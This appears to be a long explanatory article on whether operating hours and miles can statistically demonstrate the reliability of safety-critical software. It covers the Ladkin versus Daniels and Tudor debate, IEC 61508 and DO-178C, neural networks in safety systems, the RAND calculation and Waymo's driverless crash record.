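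Daniels and Tudor also worry about hidden modes, such as the flight simulator in Microsoft's Excel 97, which users opened with a long sequence of keystrokes. Ladkin answers that the models already account for such modes if their triggers occur at random. That works well enough for accidents, but not for sabotage, which Daniels and Tudor also raise. An attacker who plants a hidden function can choose a trigger that will not occur until the attacker wants it to, so past frequencies do not help predict it. Ladkin acknowledges that non-random triggers make modelling difficult.

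### A million copies for one hour each

Daniels and Tudor's last objection is to adding up hours from separate units. They say that one copy running for a million hours counts statistically the same as a million copies running for an hour each, but that the second experiment gives no confidence that the software will run for two hours. Ladkin restates the comparison as one copy running a million trials and a million copies running one trial each. He considers these the same, or very nearly the same, Bernoulli process and says that Daniels and Tudor offer no argument for a difference.

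Ladkin is right about software that resets before every trial, but not about software that accumulates state. In the 16-bit counter example, a million copies that each run once all start from zero and never reach the fault, while one copy that runs a million times without a reset fails 15 times. Ladkin had already excluded such software in his reply about the counter, so he is consistent, but his answer does not cover the continuously running equipment for which suppliers usually add up hours. He says that hours call for a continuous-time model, but he answers only for trials.

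Neither side calculates how much pooling hours across copies can distort a failure-rate claim. Suppose a fault makes each copy fail once every T hours. A single copy can run for at most T hours without failing, which supports an upper limit of 3/T on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The true rate is 1/T, so the claim is correct, even though a failure is imminent. If N copies start together, they can run for a total of NT hours without failing, which supports an upper limit of 3/(NT). With more than three copies, that limit is below the true rate and the claim is false.

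The leap-year program behaves in this way, and restarting it does not help, because every copy uses the same calendar. One copy's 35,040 hours support a failure rate of no more than one in 11,680 hours, and a program that fails once in four years meets that limit. A thousand copies would collect 35 million hours, enough for SIL 3 by Ladkin's figures, and then all fail on the same day. An assessor who accepts pooled hours therefore needs evidence that the units do not all reach a fault at the same time, and that their runs were as long as those in the intended use.

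Daniels and Tudor accept that the Bernoulli assumption may hold for a simple interlock that keeps no state. Ladkin accepts that nobody can take numbers from Annex D without checking that they apply. The two sides differ mainly on how much software is suitable. Ladkin writes in the 2022 reply that one can "very often" show a program's trials to be Bernoulli, which sounds much more hopeful than what he told Leveson in 2013. The two statements are compatible, since a program's runs can be independent even when its supplier lacks the records to evaluate them.

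### Proof, and the record behind it

Daniels and Tudor would rely on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. They describe a 2018 trial in which a manufacturing research group at Warwick University had engineers look for 48 errors planted in automotive software. Human review, an existing commercial tool and Modelworks, a formal tool made by Tudor's company D-RisQ, each found all 48. Modelworks also found a 49th error that nobody had planted, and was 60–80% faster. The trial is evidence that proof can save time, but it did not measure how reliably the checked software performs in service.

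Daniels and Tudor also cite evidence from civil aviation, where developers follow DO-178C, a guidance document on airborne software, or its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B. They say that in nearly 30 years nobody has blamed the loss of an airliner in passenger service on such software failing to implement its requirements. They conclude that the situation is better than Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993.

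This is itself an argument from operating history, because it uses a clean record as evidence about future aircraft. That evidence is relevant only if future projects resemble past ones. Daniels and Tudor could reply that they are judging a way of developing software, not estimating the failure rate of a program. They would still be inferring the future from the past, and less directly, because the record covers many different programs and a new aircraft will run a different one.

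About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote. As a rough estimate, if the fleet had averaged half that size for 30 years, with each aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year, it would have flown about 1.2 billion hours. With no losses of this kind, the record would support an upper limit on the loss rate of about 2.5 per billion hours, at 95% confidence. That is impressive for whole aircraft, but the calculation assumes that every jet carried software developed under DO-178B or C, and it counts only failures that destroyed the aircraft.

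It also leaves out cases where software did exactly what its requirements specified. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software trimmed the nose fully down after a sensor failed, as required. Daniels and Tudor discuss these accidents and conclude that requirements are now the weak link. Formal languages can make requirements clearer and more consistent, but proving that a program meets its requirements does not prove that the requirements are safe. An operating record that counts every dangerous outcome would include such cases.

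Ladkin is not hostile to formal methods, and he agrees in *The Use of Formal Methods* that practical statistical assessment of software falls far short of the level that acceptable safety requires. But he objects to abandoning it because of what he calls Michael's Problem, named after a colleague whose company would have to rewrite its long-serving sensor software to comply with IEC 61508. Ladkin argues that if engineers refuse to learn from operating data, they have no way to justify keeping the old program.

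A third option is to keep the old program and verify it formally, if its source code and specification are good enough. Keeping it based on its record alone requires a trustworthy record, which suppliers often lack. In Ladkin's 2013 thread, Bertrand Ricque, who was helping to write the standard, said he knew of no manufacturer with a solid process for collecting data from users. Some only adjusted their reliability estimates by how many units customers returned for repair, although customers usually threw cheap electronics away. A supplier that claims "no software failures in decades" may therefore only know that no customer reported one.

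### Supplementing a short history

Evidence about a program's design can make up for some missing hours. Ladkin outlines one way of combining the two in *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, which summarizes work by Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby. The approach uses a system with two channels. Channel A does the full job and is as complex as it needs to be. Channel B is very simple, and its main task is to bring the system to a safe state if A fails dangerously. The system must also detect A's failures perfectly.

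Engineers cannot simply multiply the two channels' failure probabilities, because both may fail on the same difficult demands. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by asking whether B is perfect, meaning that it will never fail. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. They assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability that the system fails on a demand is then at most

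p_A × p_B.

The multiplication is valid because whether B is perfect does not change from one demand to the next. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A on a particular demand gives no further information about whether B is perfect.

In practice nobody knows these two values, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. If the engineers misunderstood what the plant needs, for example, both channels may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby put such shared causes into a separate term, C, and assume that both channels fail when one occurs. With P_A and P_B as the assessor's average estimates otherwise, the probability of system failure is

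C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

Ladkin sets P_A and P_B at 10⁻³ each and C at 10⁻⁵, which he says is the lowest figure the British nuclear industry allows for common causes. (He gives the limit for C per operating hour, but the formula needs a probability per demand.) The result is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the whole system to show this at 95% confidence would take about 270,000 failure-free demands, whereas showing that channel A meets a limit of 10⁻³ takes about 3,000.

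The saving depends on the figure for B. Ladkin thinks an assessor could arrive at a 10⁻³ chance that B is imperfect by examining its formal verification and considering whether the tools are sound and the specification is complete and correct. To check this figure statistically with the same 95% rule, the assessor would need about 3,000 comparable programs, all verified in the same way and all known to be perfect. No such collection is likely to exist, so the figure depends on judgement. Shared causes account for about 91% of the final result, so improving either channel further would hardly change it.

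In 2013, Ladkin more tentatively suggested using a Markov model to compensate for the sensor's missing hours. Compilers and chips can make a program behave differently on what look like identical inputs, because part of the machine's state is hidden. Ladkin therefore proposes a "Folk Theorem" that software running on hardware that does not fail behaves as a Markov process. Since nobody can observe the full state, he substitutes the sequence of functions the software has performed so far.

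Such a model could help if a dangerous failure needed a combination of more common events. Suppose it requires two independent events in the same hour, each with a probability of one in 1,000. In half a million hours, each event would occur about 500 times, enough to estimate its frequency well, but the combination would probably occur at most once. The supplier could then estimate the probability of the failure by multiplying the two frequencies. This works only if the events are independent and nothing else can cause the failure.

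### What the standards accept

DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software developed by its methods. It also offers no guidance on software reliability models because, in its words, available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Daniels and Tudor take this as a rejection of statistical techniques like Ladkin's. But the passage, which Michael Holloway of NASA posted in full in Ladkin's thread, concerns predictions based on features of development, such as the program's structure and the rate at which testers find defects. Counting failures in operation is a different method. Holloway also noted that a sentence in DO-178B had let applicants propose a reliability model if the certification authority agreed, and that DO-178C, the 2011 revision, dropped it.

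IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for validating SIL 4 systems, where the method needs the most evidence. Ladkin reports that UK nuclear regulation requires statistical evaluation of emergency systems, such as those that shut down a reactor.

IEC TS 61508-3-1 (IEC, 2016) sets out requirements for reusing older software on the grounds that it is "proven in use", but only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. The third edition of IEC 61508 will move these requirements into the main software part of the standard. According to IEC's summary, it will also extend them to systematic capability levels SC 3 and SC 4, which grade protection against design faults and correspond to SIL 3 and SIL 4. IEC has also revised Annex D, with new wording, explanations and examples.

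Voting on both parts closed on 13 November 2026, and in early December the 2010 edition was still in force. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists publication as expected in early 2027. Extending the requirements to higher levels does not make the statistical evidence easier to collect. Ladkin reported when he opened the 2013 thread that most people in the discussion thought it implausible that companies would have good enough data even for SIL 2. SIL 3 requires ten times as many operating hours.

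## What the argument means for machine learning and self-driving cars

Ladkin's conditions are harder to check for a learned component, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The usual example is a neural network, which computes outputs from inputs using a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. An engineer can read an ordinary program to find out which inputs it uses and when it clears its memory, but reading a network's weights reveals very little. The case for a network's reliability therefore has to depend more on its operating record.

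In November 2018 Olwen Morgan, a subscriber to the safety mailing list, argued that engineers could deal with AI in critical systems only by building up experience of what can go wrong. Ladkin (2018), in *AI and safety*, disagreed. He said that under IEC 61508 engineers have to show that a network at a particular point in a system poses an acceptable risk and, if they can't, must remove it or reduce the risk some other way. He added that it is wrong to treat reliability figures, which count failures whether or not they hurt anyone, as measures of safety.

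Ladkin took his examples from aircraft. In 1989 the crew of a DC-10 lost the use of all their control surfaces and tried to land at Sioux City using only the engines. NASA and Boeing later flew an MD-11 in which a neural network translated the pilots' usual commands into changes in engine thrust. The experiment succeeded, but Ladkin was cautious when he summarized a book on such research. For networks that finish training before the flight, he answered "maybe", provided that engineers can handle the Liapunov functions. A Liapunov function works like a measure of energy. If engineers can show that it always falls after a disturbance, they know the aircraft will settle back into steady flight. For networks that keep learning in flight, he answered "no", because airworthiness rules require evidence of failure rates around one in a billion hours and nobody can supply it for such a network.

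Ladkin returned to the subject when ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report that gives guidance on AI and functional safety but sets no requirements. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), he writes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose inner workings nobody can analyse. He says statistical techniques could "theoretically" fill the gap, but calls their use for safety-related software controversial. The paper does not consider large language models.

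Ladkin mainly objects to the design that TR 5469 assumes. In that design, a model holds the knowledge and a conventional algorithm queries it, so engineers can often assess the algorithm by existing methods. In the MD-11, the network was part of the controller. If it gave a wrong command, the aircraft would move wrongly, so Ladkin argues that any safety function must come between the network and the actuators.

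### The conditions applied to a network

Ladkin does not apply his conditions for operating evidence one by one to a network in either text. The analysis here is inferred from those conditions, except for the points attributed to him.

A network that has fixed weights and starts each run from the same state can have a failure rate in the same sense as ordinary software. Deciding what counts as a failure is harder. Ladkin calls a domain "vague" when questions about it lack definite answers, and he says engineers use networks mostly in such domains. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across the road. As Ladkin recounts, the car had sensed her, but its classification of her kept changing and resetting during the last five seconds before the collision. The whole encounter is a better unit to count than the single image, because its outcome was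 clear, while evaluators could disagree about whether "bicycle" was a correct classification.

Retraining changes the weights and so produces a new program. Les Chambers, another subscriber to the list, wrote in 2025 that changing "a parameter in a neural network" invalidates any claim based on operating hours. In his 2024 paper, Ladkin cites work by Ross Anderson's group on networks that turn out differently when the same training data arrive in a different order. Even retraining on identical data could therefore move the failures to different inputs. A network that learns continuously cannot build up an operating record for any one version.

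The operational profile is also harder to compare. Any feature of a camera image might affect a network's output, and nobody can list all such features. An assessor can compare broad conditions, such as weather and type of road, but can't be sure that these capture the features that matter.

Undetected failures may be the worst problem. A network gives an answer to every input, and a wrong answer need not raise an error. If it overlooks a pedestrian on the far pavement, the car drives on and the log shows an ordinary trip. A log without errors is therefore weak evidence that the network is reliable, unless people check the network's answers against what was there. Crashes are much easier to notice, so statistics are more useful for judging the whole car than the network.

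### The RAND calculation

The best-known calculation for whole cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND. They took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark and calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they matched it. This is the 3/r rule with miles in place of hours. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

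That assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars would have to drive to estimate their death rate to within 20%. After x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x, so a 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles. About 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match human drivers on this measure. Kalra and Paddock noted that this was only a theoretical minimum. Google's test cars had already been in two injury crashes in 1.3 million miles.

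The paper came up on the safety mailing list in December 2025, in the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), which Ladkin started before reading it. After reading it, he was disappointed that it mentioned neither of the 1993 papers that had made the same argument for aircraft. He found nothing outdated in its questions, calculations or answers, and expected Bayesian methods to give similar results. He overstated one finding, writing that the calculations ruled out showing that self-driving cars did better than human drivers on deaths or injuries. Kalra and Paddock had made an exception for injuries if the cars had none.

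Phil Koopman, who writes on the safety of autonomous vehicles, thought the paper was dated because researchers have since found many ways in which such calculations can mislead. Every software update and every change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience. Human crash rates vary widely, and companies have an incentive to choose a flattering benchmark. A good average can also hide "risk hot-spots", such as extra danger to one group of road users. Most of these problems mean that a count of miles may support less than it appears to, so they don't justify requiring fewer miles than RAND calculated.

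Derek Jones accepted the 8.8 billion miles but called the 400 years "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but a fleet that size is already in mass use. If its cars were exactly as dangerous as those driven by humans, about 96 people would die before the estimate was precise enough.

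Lorenzo Strigini, co-author of one of the 1993 papers, replied to Jones that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify allowing mass use, not whether a fleet already on the road has proved safe enough. He compared the problem to certifying airliners. Regulators can see that most past types have been safe, but they have to decide whether a new type will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design. In an earlier post, Strigini had agreed with Koopman that the assumption of an unchanging car in unchanging conditions is normally false. He still found the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is clearly too optimistic.

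### What the driverless record supports in 2026

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has the largest record of any deployed fleet. According to its safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is just short of RAND's 275 million, which is enough only if there were no deaths.

Waymo's record on injuries is now strong. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The human figure includes a correction for injury crashes not reported to the police, without which the reduction would be about 74%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo reports a reduction of 95%, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, chance could affect the result, but even the upper 95% limit on Waymo's rate is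 about 86% below the human rate.

Researchers using other methods reach similar results. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer such crashes with injuries. Peer-reviewed comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, summarized in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found an 80% lower injury-crash rate at 7.1 million miles. At 56.7 million miles, they found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer injury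 insurance claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars.

Koopman's warning about benchmarks is still justified. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The two sources define the area differently, and Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and for the streets its cars use most. They agree on the overall reduction partly because Teoh and colleagues also count fewer of Waymo's own crashes. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in those crashes were empty, which lowers the number of injuries without any improvement in driving.

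The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars in 50 million miles, but that is too few miles to show much. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a driverless fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time.

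At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries. It counts about three crashes in that combined category, so at most about three were fatal, leaving aside cases in which it could not obtain a police report. The record would support a lower death rate than for human drivers at 95% confidence only if no more than one crash was fatal. This calculation is rough because the cities and years do not match exactly.

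None of this shows that the cars are as safe as they should be. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues note that having fewer crashes than humans does not make a fleet "safe". They also warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to cities that Waymo enters later.

### Adding what engineers knew before the road tests

RAND's method uses only a car's miles as evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) adds evidence from before the road tests. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors could justify. The paper's method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires much less, such as 90% confidence that the car has met its designers' goal. Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method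 uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

In their example the goal is a death rate g one hundred times lower than that of American drivers, h. An assessor has confidence θ that the car meets the goal, and wants to claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. In the least favourable case, the car either only just meets the goal or is only just worse than human drivers. After n miles without a death, the probability that the claim is true is then at least

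θ exp(−gn) / [θ exp(−gn) + (1 − θ) exp(−hn)].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (h − g).

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. One who starts at 50% needs 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure, and one who starts at 10% needs 476 million. Ladkin expected Bayesian results to be similar to RAND's, which is right for a starting confidence of 50% but wrong by a factor of four for 90%.

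The saving depends on justifying the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car could have a simple safety subsystem, with no learned components, to stop it. Engineers could verify that subsystem by conventional means, as with the simple second channel in Littlewood and Rushby's approach. But 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is a strong belief to hold before it has driven on a public road.

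A single death would also remove the reduction in required miles. Applying their formula to the same example with one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the ordinary rule would require about 435 million. The least favourable belief is then that a car meeting the goal is nearly perfect, with one death per 10¹⁵ miles. A death in such a car would be almost impossible, so it counts heavily in favour of the alternative, that the car is worse than human drivers.

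### New software and new cities

Zhao and colleagues also ask how much of a driving record still counts after the car is changed or moved to another city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor started with 90% confidence in it. If the new version is certainly no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure it is no worse, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. With no old record, the same formula gives about 79 million and 194 million. The old miles therefore replace about 60 million new ones when the assessor is 99% sure, but only about 20 million at 80%.

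Waymo does not divide its published crash record by software release because, it explains, smaller samples would weaken the statistics. It relies on a separate safety review to approve each release, and the crash record serves as a check on that review. Daniels and Tudor make a similar argument from aviation, using the record of past programs to support confidence in a different one.

If every release restarts the count, the effect depends on the kind of harm. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove roughly 3.5 million miles a week in its four largest areas. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 13 injury crashes at their average rate, and Waymo's cars would have two or three at theirs. If the whole fleet ran a single release, one week would be enough to show that it injures fewer people than human drivers do. It would take about four weeks without a serious injury to rule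 out the human rate of serious injuries, and about nine months without a fatal crash to rule out the human rate of fatal crashes. At this mileage, a company that updates its software more often than every nine months cannot show from the record of one release alone that it kills fewer people than human drivers do.

A bad release could also go unnoticed in the pooled figures. If one release caused injuries at five times the usual rate for a week, it would add about ten crashes to a total of about 180.

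The evidence on new cities is more encouraging. Across Waymo's five areas, its injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate varies more than threefold. But those areas get little snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. In July 2026 Waymo said it would soon drive without a human in Denver, where it snows every winter. It also plans to operate in London, where traffic drives on the left.
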